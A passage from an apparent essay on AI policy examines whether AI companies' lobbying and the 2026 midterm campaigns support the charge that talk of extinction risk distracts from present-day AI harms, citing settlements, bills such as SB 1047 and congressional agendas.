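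Existing law can be powerful. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle claims that its social media products harmed children, though it admitted no wrongdoing. *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the settlement limits teenagers' use of Meta's platforms at night and provides for an independent auditor. The White House accord also provides for outside auditors, but only the settlement is a legal agreement that attorneys general can enforce. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Liability, Public Safety* (2026), Erie Meyer, a former federal technology official who wants AI companies held liable, also expresses interest in state attorneys general.

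Not all AI ethics advocates think lawsuits are enough. Amba Kak, who helps lead the AI Now Institute, welcomed the Meta settlement but said in Democracy Now!'s *As Meta Agrees to $17B Settlement, Now Is the Time to Regulate* (2026) that "we cannot be relying on fines" after the harm has happened. She wants rules that change the business model. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, point out that the models involved in the summer's break-ins were still in testing, so rules about products on sale would have come too late. One can agree with Gebru that companies should obey existing law and still think the law needs additions.

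### Which laws the companies fought

Lobbying by AI companies mostly doesn't fit the deliberate version of the charge, which claims that they use extinction as a decoy. If they did, they should support, or at least not oppose, laws on catastrophic risk while fighting laws on present-day harms.

OpenAI's lobbying in Europe comes closest to fitting the charge. Time reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act while its chief executive, Sam Altman, was calling for global regulation. In 2022 it had told officials that its general models should not automatically count as "high-risk", a category whose strict rules cover uses such as hiring and credit. Google and Microsoft had made similar arguments. OpenAI was resisting a law on present-day harms not long before Altman signed the extinction statement.

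In California, though, OpenAI also opposed SB 1047, as did Google, Meta and Andreessen's firm. A company using extinction risk to distract legislators would have had reason to welcome a summer spent debating it. The simplest explanation is that these companies oppose laws that could cost them a lot, whatever the subject. Some of their executives call for regulation in general and then object to each bill, which is hypocritical but doesn't require a plan to distract anyone.

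Anthropic, by contrast, asked for changes to SB 1047, then told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and it endorsed SB 53 in 2025. This fits the claim that the diversion is deliberate, but it fits sincere fear at least as well. To tell the two apart, a critic would need to show Anthropic fighting laws on bias or labor. There seems to be no prominent case of this, but companies can leave such lobbying to trade associations, which makes their own positions hard to trace.

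In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a measure that would have blocked most state regulation of AI for ten years. It threatened laws on discrimination and catastrophic risk alike. The Financial Times reported that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were lobbying for it, while Amodei opposed it publicly. Child safety groups, state officials and many people from both AI ethics and AI safety also fought it, so talk of extinction did not stop them from defending the same state laws. The Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1.

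The companies and their investors then turned to elections. *The 2026 Midterms Could Decide AI's Future* (Urwin, 2025) describes political groups with money from OpenAI, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz that aimed to elect opponents of strict regulation, though the OpenAI money came from its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife rather than the company. One of the groups spent heavily against Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind a state law on catastrophic risk. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. Maréchal is right that people worried about extinction spend money on politics, but people who want lawmakers to ignore that risk do too.

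Researchers critical of the industry have reached a compatible result. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) studied how AI companies and governments capture regulation. The three arguments they found most often, none of which concerns extinction, were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. They also found that evading the law, including laws on privacy, copyright and labor, was one of the most common mechanisms of capture, which supports Gebru on another point.

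Lobbying records show which bill a company opposed, but not why its chief executive gave a speech about human extinction. The company could have wanted the speech to influence investors and opposed the bill to keep its costs down.

### What candidates campaigned on

The November 2026 midterms showed which AI problems politicians thought would win votes. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* notes that the 2024 campaign had brought deepfakes of Taylor Swift and robocalls imitating Joe Biden. This time, according to WilmerHale, candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and utility bills that voters blamed on data centers. The midterms came less than two months after Coxon's warning, so if extinction talk had taken over politics, it should have been more prominent in those campaigns.

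Roll Call's *The data centers are coming. Is Congress ready?* (2026) describes a data center plan covering 10,000 acres near two small tourist towns in Tucker County, West Virginia, where local Republicans' worries conflict with the hope of "liquid gold". Voters who see the site from the road and pay an electric bill every month can form an opinion about it without having a view on superintelligence.

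This should only partly reassure AI ethics researchers. WilmerHale's list of campaign issues also leaves out wrongful arrests, biased loan decisions and the Kenyan workers who labeled violent text. Even before anyone warned about extinction, those workers couldn't vote in American elections, and the people misidentified by facial recognition were too few to swing one.

Surveillance may get more attention in the next Congress, when Democrats take control of both houses on January 3, 2027. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks what lawmakers say they will investigate and sorts the plans into categories that include data centers, chips, the White House's ties to industry, and surveillance by immigration authorities. Extinction doesn't have its own category, though hearings on AI companies could cover it. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming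 speaker, has promised a wide-ranging investigation of Nvidia and the Commerce Department.

WilmerHale expects lawmakers to concentrate on chip exports, the military's use of AI, cyberattacks and how companies test their models. It also expects questions about bias, especially where a model's answers match a foreign government's official positions. A committee could examine that kind of bias without addressing discrimination in lending or employment.
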